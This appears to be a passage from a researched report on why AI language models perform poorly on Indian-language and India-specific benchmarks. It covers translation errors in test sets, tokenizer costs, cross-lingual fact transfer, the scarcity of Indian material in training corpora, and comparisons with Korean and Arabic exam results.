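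Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest overall of 20 models, with 58%, followed by GPT-5 with 45%. The table shows their scores on both kinds of question in seven languages.

| Language | GPT-5, knowledge | GPT-5, language | Gemini, knowledge | Gemini, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 44.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 78.6 |
| Maithili | 41.4 | 60.8 | 50.4 | 85.4 |
| Rajasthani | 40.8 | 54.5 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
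| Nepali | 41.5 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Dogri | 45.1 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Santali | 40.1 | 43.4 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Sanskrit | 57.8 | 43.2 | 74.4 | 64.4 |

Except in Sanskrit, both models did better on language questions than on knowledge questions. The gaps in Odia and Maithili are far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5's gaps of about 3 points in Dogri and Santali could be. Gujarati has only about six language questions, too few for a useful comparison.

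If a weak command of Odia were the main problem, the models should do at least as badly on questions about Odia grammar and vocabulary as on questions about who wrote which play. The result therefore suggests missing knowledge, at least for these two models. But the labels don't cleanly separate language ability from knowledge. One Dogri question labelled as language asks for the smallest unit of language, and a model could learn the answer from a linguistics textbook written in English.

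The knowledge questions are also unusual because they mostly cover each language's literature at postgraduate level. In MILU, which draws on less specialised exams, Llama-3.1-70B did much worse in Language Studies than in History. *INDICPARAM* shows that literary facts are hard for models, but this doesn't mean the languages are easy for them.

### Translation errors look like language gaps

Besides the translation defects in MILU, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists ways that questions went wrong when strong language models translated a school science test with general instructions:

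- A question asks what scientists consider "except" one thing, and the translation weakens or drops the "except". The answer key now marks a wrong option as right.
- Two opposite options, such as "increase" and "decrease", receive similar or identical translations.
- A genetics question distinguishes *RR*, *Rr* and *rr*. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so the options can become the same if the translator converts them.

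Translation can also make a question easier. Some models corrected mistakes in the source while translating it, so the new version no longer matched the original.

Automatic checks miss many of these errors. The researchers had one model translate and another judge and correct the result. Native speakers then reviewed a sample of the translations that passed and considered only 73% valid. The figure was 96% in Nepali, 49% in Urdu and 47% in Tamil, so comparing scores in Nepali and Tamil without further corrections would partly have measured translation quality. The published tests include the reviewers' corrections.

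Even translations attributed to people can be poor. MMMLU is a supposedly human-translated version of MMLU in several languages, but Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that its Hindi read like old machine translation and was sometimes ungrammatical. In a blind comparison of 50 questions, a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of their votes, an edited version of the original won 38%, and the original won 17%.

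*IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how well models turn questions into database queries. Native speakers compared its machine translations with the English originals. Across five languages, an estimated 8% of translations changed the meaning. The share was 5% in Hindi, 7% in Tamil and 13% in Marathi.

A translation error rate of 8% can create a noticeable gap in scores. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly if the translations were sound. If translation errors make 8% of the questions unanswerable and the model guesses on those, its score will be 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 25, or about 76%. The 4-point drop would look like a weakness in the language. For this reason, *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), which machine-translated 980 questions into six Indian languages, treats the drops in scores from English as an upper limit on the effect of language.

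### One sentence, six tokens or fifty-five

Tokenizers split even good translations into more tokens than the English text. The Marathi for "I am going to the market today" is *mi aaj bajarat jat ahe*. In Devanagari script it has 17 letters and vowel signs of three bytes each and four spaces of one byte each, for a total of 55 bytes. A tokenizer that had learned nothing about Marathi would produce 55 tokens, one per byte.

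GPT-4's tokenizer averages about one token per character in Devanagari, so it would need roughly 20 tokens for the five-word sentence. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's newer tokenizer needs six. The newer tokenizer therefore keeps four of the words whole and splits one in two, perhaps *bajarat*, which joins "market" and "in".

Short everyday sentences like this one take unusually few tokens. Arimbur and colleagues also counted tokens in 2,009 longer sentences translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each tokenizer needed for every token of the English version.

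| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average English sentence takes 26 tokens. The same content takes about 41 in Hindi, 52 in Tamil, 131 in Odia and 358 in Santali written in its own script, Ol Chiki.

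Splitting a name into fragments may make recall harder because the fragments mean little separately, so the model has to combine them before it can connect the name with related facts. In the IndicKLAR test, languages that needed more tokens had lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.72 for three models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. GPT-4o's results on *IndicMMLU-Pro* mostly follow the same order. It scored highest in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which need the fewest tokens, but it scored higher in Punjabi than in Tamil, although Punjabi needs about a third more tokens.

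These correlations don't show that splitting words into more tokens causes the errors. A language with little text usually gets a poor tokenizer and also gives the model little to learn from, and either could lower the model's score in that language. An efficient tokenizer evidently isn't enough to close the gap with English. Sarvam 30B's tokenizer needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, yet the model scored 11 points lower in Odia on *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*.

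### Why a fact learned in English may not surface in Tamil

To answer a question in Tamil about Odisha using a fact learned from English text, a model must recognise that the Tamil and English names refer to the same place, recall the fact, and write the answer in Tamil. Training on English text gives it practice only in recalling the fact.

The results with mixed questions suggest that models often fail at the first step, because putting the question's content words in English nearly closed the gap. Other research points to the third step. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of models' internal calculations in which the right answer appeared in the middle layers but was lost as the model converted it into the target language. In the Nigerian experiment, letting models answer in English barely helped, so failure at the third step can't be the whole explanation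 for every kind of fact.

Von Rad and colleagues measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly in some languages but not others. They used the same multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Bengali. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 54% in the nine languages with the most text and 42% in the other three, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili. It answered only 5% of the questions correctly in all 12 languages.

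Some of the inconsistency between languages is due to luck, so a correct answer in one language doesn't show that the model knew the fact. With four options and 12 attempts, a model that guessed separately each time would get 97% of the facts right at least once.

Their training experiment provides better evidence. They rewarded Qwen for correct answers in each of 12 languages, with a bonus when all 12 were correct. They then tested it with questions about other facts, which it had to answer in its own words. Its score rose by 9 points in the training languages and by 8 points in ten other languages. Since the training didn't contain those facts, the model had probably learned many of them earlier and got better at retrieving them. It may also have improved because it learned to give answers in the expected form.

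Transfer is limited, though, when a fact is rare. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text, while blocking other ways it could have learned the facts being tested. Persian, like Tamil, shares no script and almost no vocabulary with English. Facts transferred to Persian only if they were well represented in the English text, and many well-represented facts still didn't transfer.

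If the same is true of English and Tamil, the two problems make each other worse. A fact about a Tamil Nadu village council that appears in only a few English documents is hard for a model to learn in English. Even if the model learns it, the fact is unlikely to carry over to Tamil, so the model would need to learn it again from Tamil text.

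## How much Indian material is in the training data?

Text in Indian languages makes up less than 1% of the web archive that most developers start from. Writing about India is harder to measure because much of it is in English, and open collections rarely label text by subject. Outsiders cannot measure the amount of either in the training data of most commercial models.

### Web pages, Wikipedia articles and tokens

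The archive comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) lists shares for ten Indian languages that add up to 0.47% of the archive. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English made up 41% of a 2026 crawl.

The table compares these shares with the number of first-language speakers in India. It also shows the size of each language's Wikipedia in December 2026 and the amount of text in Sangraha, an open corpus from AI4Bharat described in *IndicLLMSuite* (2024). Sangraha has 251 billion tokens, but 163 billion of them are machine translations, some written in Latin letters, of English Wikipedia and its sister sites. The table counts only the rest, which came from websites, documents and recordings.

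| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Wikipedia articles (thousands) | Sangraha tokens (billions) | Sangraha tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 0.197 | 173 | 25.0 | 47 |
| Bengali | 97 | 0.108 | 194 | 16.2 | 167 |
| Marathi | 83 | 0.024 | 105 | 3.5 | 42 |
| Telugu | 81 | 0.018 | 132 | 4.4 | 54 |
| Tamil | 69 | 0.044 | 193 | 5.5 | 80 |
| Gujarati | 55 | 0.011 | 31 | 4.2 | 77 |
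| Kannada | 44 | 0.015 | 36 | 2.2 | 49 |
| Odia | 38 | not listed | 21 | 1.2 | 32 |
| Malayalam | 35 | 0.024 | 90 | 3.3 | 94 |
| Punjabi | 33 | not listed | 60 | 1.2 | 37 |
| Assamese | 15 | 0.002 | 27 | 0.3 | 21 |

Bengali has the most text per speaker, partly because some of that text was written in Bangladesh. Assamese has the least text by most of these measures, even per speaker.

European languages have far more text per speaker. Finnish, with about 5.5 million speakers, makes up 0.37% of Common Crawl. That is nearly twice Hindi's share, and about 180 times as many pages per speaker. The eleven Wikipedias in the table have about 1.06 million articles in total, while the Polish Wikipedia has 1.72 million. Even the Welsh Wikipedia, with 285,000 articles, is larger than any of the eleven.

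The smallest of India's scheduled languages barely appear in the training data. Dogri has 2.6 million first-language speakers, according to census figures in *Anuvani-LID* (2026), but Sangraha contains only about 60,000 tokens of it, less than a short novel.

Estimates of how much Hindi the web contains vary widely. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks* (2026) puts Hindi at less than 0.1% of websites in July 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, puts it at 3.77% of web content, about 19 times its share of Common Crawl. That estimate is based partly on figures for speakers and internet access, so it may overstate how much Hindi people publish. For a sample of the most visited sites, OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* gives Hindi only 0.75%. Burkert and colleagues warn that Common Crawl's figures probably understate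 languages in non-Latin scripts, so its Hindi share may be too low.

### From a share to a number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If that text had the same mix of languages as Common Crawl, the Hindi part would be:

0.1967% × 15 trillion = 0.001967 × 15,000 billion ≈ 29.5 billion tokens

Kannada would have about 2.2 billion tokens and Assamese about 350 million. English, at 41%, would have more than 6 trillion.

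These figures are only a rough guide to what Meta used. Common Crawl's shares count pages, which vary in length, and developers change the mix of languages. Vaidya and colleagues note that Indian languages make up 7.7% of the multilingual corpus Google made from Common Crawl. Hindi is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, so Meta had a reason to include more of it.

The supply of Hindi text limits how far a developer can raise Hindi's share of the training data. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes the largest public multilingual collection of its kind. That collection has 28.7 billion Hindi tokens, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*, a survey of open datasets. Used once each, they would fill only 0.19% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. To raise the share much further, a developer would have to combine overlapping collections, repeat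 text, add translations or find new sources.

More may be available than the public collections suggest. The same survey describes an Indian project, MILA, that had extracted 410 billion tokens in Indic languages from Common Crawl but had not yet released them.

A small share can still be a lot of text. At HPLT's ratio of tokens to words, 29.5 billion Hindi tokens are about 20 billion words, the equivalent of 250,000 books of 80,000 words each. Whether a model could learn Indian history or music from this text depends on the subjects it covers.

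### Text in Indian languages and text about India

Much of India's case law is in English because the constitution makes English the default language of the Supreme Court and the High Courts, though some High Courts also allow Hindi in their proceedings. Lower courts often work in their state's language, so their records are less likely to be in English.

Indian scholarship also leans towards English. As recently as 2026, researchers could title a paper *On the First Computer Science Research Paper in an Indian Language*.

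Language and subject can therefore combine in four ways:

| | About India | About other places, or no place |
|---|---|---|
| **In English** | Supreme Court judgments, Indian newspapers | Most English web pages |
| **In an Indian language** | Debates in a state assembly, a district's local news | Translated physics lectures, product listings |

Counts by language combine Indian-language text about India with Indian-language text about other subjects, and they leave out English text about India. In the part of Sangraha that came from checked sources, the English text, which the researchers chose for its Indian content, has 7.9 billion words, and the Hindi text has 7.5 billion. *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora* adds 2.9 billion words of English from Vaarta, a collection of Indian news articles. These totals reflect where the researchers looked, so they don't give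 the share of all English text that is about India. But they do show that counts of Indian-language text alone leave out a large body of Indian material.

Translation adds text in Indian languages without necessarily adding anything about India. In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released 2.6 trillion tokens in all 22 scheduled languages, described in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. That is more than 30 times the Indian-language text that Sangraha collected from original sources. But every document is a translation of an English web page, so the Odia text won't include a fact about a village festival unless an English page mentions it.

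Sangraha's collected text has a milder form of this problem. It includes course materials from NPTEL, an Indian programme of university lectures in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Most of the lectures were in English, and many were translated into 11 Indian languages. The translations give a model more Tamil text about engineering, but not about Tamil history. *FineWeb2* (2025) collects web text in more than 1,800 combinations of language and script, and in many of the smaller languages almost all the text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia.

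To estimate how much of a corpus is about India, researchers could draw a random sample of documents, in English as well as Indian languages, and label each with its subject and the place it concerns. They could then compare, say, the number of documents on Indian music with the number on Indian constitutional law. Most open datasets lack such detailed labels, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*. Lists of websites and source types give only indirect clues.

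### Music, ritual and local history

News sites supply much of the Indian-language web. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of Indian-language web pages with images, lists the sites that contributed the most documents. A Hindi health site provided about 346,000, and the Hindi sites of the broadcasters News18 and Zee News provided more than 300,000 each. Other large contributors include the Hindi pages of the shopping site Alibaba (278,000), a Tamil blog on Islam (261,000) and a Bangladeshi government office (234,000). The list suggests that models are trained on far more text about current events than about the history of drumming. It doesn't prove that music or ritual is missing, since news sites also cover concerts and festivals.

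Older religious and scholarly writing is more likely to exist only as scanned pages. Sanskrit, the language of many Hindu rituals and of classic works on music and medicine, has 1.33 billion tokens in the checked part of Sangraha. About 96% of them come from PDFs and 4% from web pages, so a developer who used only web pages would miss nearly all of the Sanskrit. PDFs also supply more than half of the Assamese text and almost half of the Urdu, but only 3% of the Malayalam.

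Musicians traditionally learn by ear from a teacher, and little of that teaching ends up in text corpora. Sangraha has 1.2 billion tokens of transcribed speech, subtitles and radio talks. Hindi makes up 72% of them, mostly because the researchers transcribed about 80,000 hours of Hindi YouTube videos. Odia has only about 400,000 tokens of speech and Assamese about 600,000.

*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) points out that most training text uses the formal variety of a language, while everyday speech varies by region. For example, the Kannada word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad. A model trained only on formal writing may misunderstand a local spoken account even after someone transcribes it.

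More written sources exist for local history. Sangraha includes 2.7 million pages of debates and summaries from Parliament and the state assemblies, which cover local affairs in detail. It also has about 360,000 pages of school textbooks, including many from individual states. British officials described the history and customs of many districts in gazetteers, so some local history is available in English. These books are old, however, and cover what colonial administrators thought worth recording.

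### What never becomes digital text

Some knowledge is never written down. The 2011 census identified 1,369 mother tongues in India, and *IndicTrans2* (2023) notes that even many widely spoken ones lack an online presence. Sangraha covers only the 22 scheduled languages and English, so it leaves out about a hundred others with at least 10,000 speakers.

Research outside India suggests how much knowledge can be unique to one language. Slashdot's *Generative AI Systems Miss Vast Bodies of Human Knowledge, Study Finds* cites work on medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, which found that more than 75% of 12,495 recorded uses were unique to one local language. The figure may not hold for India, which has a long written medical tradition.

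Unwritten knowledge is unlikely to explain low exam scores, though, because examiners mostly set questions that candidates can study for, and the answers are usually in a book. ParamBench's questions about the order of music treatises, for instance, concern written works. For these benchmarks, the relevant gap is printed material that didn't reach the training data.

Nobody can calculate the share of India's printed books that remain undigitised without a reliable count of everything printed. Losses at the next step, extracting text from digitised material, are easier to measure. AI4Bharat and its partners found about 921,000 PDFs in Indic languages in the Internet Archive, a free online library, and extracted text from 437,000 of them, or 47%.

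They used Google's character recognition software to turn pictures of pages into text, but it couldn't handle seven of the scheduled languages: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri and Sindhi. To control quality and cost, the researchers also left out damaged files, low-resolution scans, and documents with fewer than 25 or more than 2,000 pages. Some of the short files were only bills and receipts, so not all of the missing 53% is lost knowledge.

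The software also made mistakes on the pages it did read. It mixed up the order of text on complicated layouts, produced overlapping passages and sometimes identified the wrong script. The researchers removed pages with many such faults, but *IndicLLMSuite* does not measure how many errors remained.

Even a low error rate could damage the names that factual questions depend on. If the software misreads 2% of characters, and its errors are independent, it would get a ten-character name entirely right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With a 5% error rate, that would fall to about 60%. A model could still learn from the misspelled copies, but its training data would contain the correct name less often.

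### What crawlers and filters leave out

Common Crawl collects mainly web pages and only a small percentage of other formats, so it misses many online PDFs, which tend to be long. In the figures from *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*, Hindi documents in a separate PDF collection average about 3,500 words, compared with 534 in HPLT 3.0.

Common Crawl has started asking speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites it has missed. The small amount of Odia in one collection suggests that this could help. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the HPLT collection, which has 120 million tokens of Odia and 860 million of Norwegian Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards.

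Sangraha, for which volunteers helped find and check websites, has 653 million tokens of Odia from the web alone. The two projects count tokens differently. HPLT's Odia tokens average 6.5 characters, about the length of a word, while Sangraha's tokenizer may split a word into several tokens. That tokenizer averages at most 2.8 tokens per word in any of Sangraha's languages, so Sangraha should have at least 230 million Odia words from the web, nearly twice HPLT's total.

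Websites also disappear. When the volunteers checked sites from older collections, they rejected many because the sites no longer worked. A developer who starts a new crawl can't recover the text from those sites unless someone kept a copy.

Web crawlers can't reach much of what Indians write online. Madva and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 900 million people would be using the internet in Indian languages by 2025, but many of them write mainly in private messages and on social media, often in Latin letters.

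Once a crawler has copied a page, software has to identify its language. This is difficult when languages share a script, as Hindi and Marathi do, and Assamese and Bengali. *Anuvani-LID* reports that Assamese, Bengali and Odia have 86–88% of their basic vocabulary in common. If a program mistakes Assamese for Bengali, the smaller language would look even scarcer, although the text might still reach the model. Text in a language the program doesn't recognise may be dropped. To reduce errors, the Sangraha team combined three identification programs and gave extra weight to one trained specifically for Indic languages. In February 2026, Common Crawl and its partners released *CommonLID*, a test of how well such programs work on web text in 109 languages.

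Next come the quality filters, which can remove a large share of what is left. For the part of Sangraha that came from older web collections, the researchers trained a simple statistical model for each language on documents from checked sources. It estimates the probability of each token from the four before it. They then calculated the perplexity of every document, a measure of how unlike the checked text it is. For a document of *N* tokens, perplexity is:

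exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log P(token | the four tokens before it))

The filter removed documents above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 80% of a sample of checked documents would pass. It removed 3% of the web documents in Telugu, 11% in Hindi, 28% in Odia, 35% in Punjabi and 41% in Malayalam.

FineWeb2's filters removed even more Hindi. They discarded 17.2 million documents and kept 22.1 million, a loss of 44% of the documents and 39% of the tokens. Much of what they removed was probably spam, menus and broken text that would have taught a model little.

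Some of the filtering rules could remove a disproportionate share of song lyrics and ritual texts. Sangraha's pipeline removes passages of web text that don't end in punctuation, documents with short lines, and documents that repeat the same word sequences too often. Many song lyrics have short, unpunctuated lines and a refrain. A perplexity filter trained mainly on ordinary prose may also reject verse or text full of technical terms. These filters could contribute to the very low scores in music, but without subject labels it is impossible to tell how much writing about music they removed.

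Finally, developers remove duplicates and near-duplicates. This keeps a news story that appeared on fifty sites from being overrepresented in the corpus. It also removes some of the repetition that helps a model remember a fact, although separately written accounts of the same event should remain.

### What companies disclose

Researchers can download Sangraha, FineWeb2 and HPLT and count what is in them, but they can rarely do this for the training data of the models people use. Vaidya and colleagues looked at 28 models that could handle Indian languages and found information about the training data for 17 of them. Even where a company gave some information, it usually didn't release the data itself.

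Developers often describe their training data only in general terms. For Llama 3.1, Vaidya and colleagues could report the total number of tokens and the supported languages, and that the text came from "publicly available sources". Indian companies aren't necessarily more open. Sarvam AI did not publish the training data for its Hindi model OpenHathi. For Sarvam-1, which covers ten Indian languages, it reported a specialised corpus of 2 trillion tokens that it built using synthetic (software-generated) text.

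A total like this doesn't measure how much of the text is about India, or how often the model was trained on it. A developer may repeat a small collection several times, drop most of a large one, or buy books and newspapers that aren't on the open web. The corpus may also have included past exam papers, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorised answers.

The missing details could help explain why Llama 3.1 beat Gemma 2 on MILU's history questions in Indian languages but not in English. Counts of Indian-language history text in each model's training data would show whether Meta had used more of it than Google. Companies could publish these counts by language and subject without releasing the text.

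## Does missing training data explain the low scores?

Missing training data probably explains some of the low scores, but the scores alone aren't enough to show this. Models answer questions about a fact more accurately when more of their training documents mention it, and models built around Korean or Arabic text do best, relative to foreign models, in the humanities. Most evidence for both patterns comes from outside India, and a model's size can produce a similar gap between subjects.

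### From low scores to missing data

The argument in the MILU paper has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open models score lower on Indian arts, society and law than on science.
2. Questions about Indian arts, society and law depend more on knowledge of India.
3. When a model scores low on a group of questions, its training text contained too little about them.
4. Therefore, the training corpora contain too little Indian cultural material.

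Gemma 2's results fit the claim about scores, but Llama 3.1's mostly don't. The claim about the questions is roughly true, though every domain also includes some that need no knowledge of India. Verma and colleagues also assume, without saying so, that low scores come from missing text, and this is the weak step in their argument. Missing text may be the cause, but a model may also score low because it didn't retain text that was in its training data, or because the questions were unusually hard.

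Verma and colleagues conclude that the results highlight a lack of cultural knowledge "in the current models and datasets". The scores are evidence only about the models, because a model could fail to learn facts that its dataset contains.

If missing data is the cause, three things should follow:

- Models should be more accurate about facts that appear in more of their training documents.
- Models trained on more text from a country should do better on its exams, with a larger advantage in local subjects than in general ones.
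- Low scores on local subjects should remain when the questions are in English.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' accuracy on a fact depends on how many training documents mention it. Their software identified the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then compared these counts with the scores of models trained on the same text.

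BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained roughly 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. That is a gain of about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

On MILU's Indian-language questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 6 points lower in history than in physics, or 8 points lower after adjusting for guessing. At BLOOM's rate, a gap that size would mean the history facts appeared in roughly a sixth as many documents as the physics facts (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). The real ratio could be very different, because Gemma is a different model and many physics questions require more than recall.

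The counts are approximate. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

The researchers also checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on these questions, so the wording wasn't the problem. But they were reading the answers rather than recalling them as an exam candidate must, so the check doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones.

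To test whether missing training data causes low scores, Kandpal and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They trained the first on a full English web corpus. For the second, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second version did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did badly on questions that had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The second version also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have lowered its scores somewhat anyway. Training a third version with a similar amount of unrelated text removed would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

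In another experiment, models received the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, so the models had understood the questions but couldn't recall the answers. Researchers could try this with ParamBench's questions about music treatises. If a model still failed after reading the right textbook page, the question or its answer key might be wrong.

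### What later studies add

Studies with other models and corpora have confirmed that models answer more accurately when the relevant information appears more often in their training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. The models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

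Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, extended the method to 12 languages, none of them Indian. They asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts and counted the documents in its training corpus that mention both parts of each fact. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93.

That figure describes groups of facts much better than single ones. Liu and colleagues tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would get each fact right. Their best rule for English, which predicted a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned the fact, was right 82% of the time. The model got about 80% of the English facts right, so always predicting a correct answer would have been almost as accurate. Nearly all the rule's errors were on frequently mentioned facts that the model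 got wrong.

In Arabic, the rule instead underestimated the model, which got 209 facts right even though they appeared in fewer documents than the rule's threshold of 3,485. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, which they found mainly for certain kinds of facts involving names. A count of Tamil documents could likewise underestimate what a model can answer in Tamil.

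Other studies suggest why a fact's frequency in the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model during training and found that the model recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone didn't determine what it learned or forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also matter.

Spelling may matter too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with how often the corpus mentioned a person or thing, and also with how often it used the particular name in the question. A model could therefore miss a question that uses a rare spelling of an Indian name even if the corpus covers the subject well.

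### Tracing cultural answers back to the corpus

Most of these studies used general trivia, but Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) focused on culture in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably eats or wears, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the model's training corpus for documents that link each dish or garment to the culture.

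An item counted as memorised for a culture if a much larger share of the item's documents pointed to that culture than to the others. Biryani, for example, counted as memorised for India. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one dish for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

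Part of this correlation comes from how the study defines memorisation. An item counts as memorised only if the corpus contains documents linking it to the culture, so items from a culture with more documents have more chances to be counted. The study is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the retraining experiment.

India was among the five cultures with the most memorised dishes, so OLMo's corpus does include material about India. But a national count can hide large regional differences. Models did much better on Delhi than on Sikkim in the SANSKRITI test, and a corpus with thousands of pages about biryani may have hardly any about Sikkimese food.

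The model also often gave a generic answer even when it had memorised a specific one. Items it produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken or a shirt, made up 79% of its answers about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorised items made up only 4% and 1%. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. A model that writes "shirt" for an Indian neighbour may still have memorised the word *salwar*, so an answer that omits a cultural detail doesn't prove that the training data lacked it.

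### Korean and Arabic exams

Researchers elsewhere have built tests from their own countries' exams, such as *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) for China. The Korean and Arabic tests are the clearest comparisons because they include scores by subject for both local and foreign models.

A local model may be better or worse than a foreign one for many reasons, such as its size. Comparing its lead in two subjects removes the part that affects both equally:

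extra lead = (local − foreign score in humanities) − (local − foreign score in science)

The table shows the differences in percentage points, which should be positive if missing training data explains the low scores. The local model in *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. In *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024), it is Jais-chat 30B, trained on both Arabic and English text. The Korean humanities figures include social science.

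| Comparison | Local model's lead in science | Local model's lead in humanities | Extra lead in humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X and Gemini Pro | −0.5 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X and GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4 | −9.1 | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| Jais-chat 30B and GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Jais-chat 30B and GPT-4 | −14.0 | −7.7 | 6.3 |

All five comparisons fit the prediction. In Korean history, HyperCLOVA X even beat GPT-4, 44% to 35%, although GPT-4 was the better model overall. Leaked exam questions probably don't explain this, since Son and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the test.

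Humanities questions are only a rough proxy for questions that require local knowledge. About 20% of a sample of the Korean questions required knowledge of Korea, and some were in science and engineering, such as one on the legal distance between an apartment block and a road. The humanities and social science group also includes psychology, which is much the same everywhere. Scores for the Korea-specific questions alone would be a better test.

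Foreign models also differ in ways that have little to do with Korean training text. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, trained largely on English and Chinese, matched Gemini Pro in science but scored 4.5 points higher in Korean humanities and social science. Chinese writing about the region may have helped, or Qwen may be better at this kind of question.

More local text doesn't guarantee a high score. The Polyglot-Ko models were trained only on Korean text, at least 167 billion tokens of it, but the largest scored 29%, barely above chance. Llama-2-70B scored 40%, although its corpus contained only about 1.2 billion Korean tokens. It had more than five times as many parameters as the largest Polyglot-Ko model and was trained on about ten times as much text in total. A model evidently needs considerable general ability before local text helps it pass an exam.

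Developers' own reports show similar local advantages. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a wider gap between Korean and other models on questions about Korean society. In *Jais 2* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model had the best score on ArabicMMLU but was only "competitive" on a translated version of the American MMLU. The advantage can extend beyond local knowledge. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the newest small Jais models also lead on a test of school mathematics in Arabic.

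Evidence from Indonesia and China is harder to use. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (2023) found that none of 24 models did well on local languages and cultures, but the test left out mathematics. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher scores for Chinese models on traditional Chinese culture, but it doesn't compare the two groups on general subjects, and its description of the score gaps contradicts its figures.

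Indian models haven't shown the same advantage. On the corrected version of MILU, Sarvam 105B scored 3 points below Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B. On *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*'s English questions about India, Sarvam 30B scored 20 points below the same Gemma model in law and 21 below it in culture. Google may have trained on as much text about India as Sarvam did, or more, so these results don't refute the missing-data explanation. They show that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what is in its training data.

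### Do the low scores remain in English?

The results are mixed. On the Nigerian test, models scored 30 points lower on statistics about Nigeria than on statistics about the United States, even in English, as we would expect if training data were missing. On BhashaBench V1's English questions, models also did worse in Ayurveda than in law. But on MILU, Gemma-2-27B's gap between science and law disappeared in English, perhaps because the English questions cover fewer local matters.

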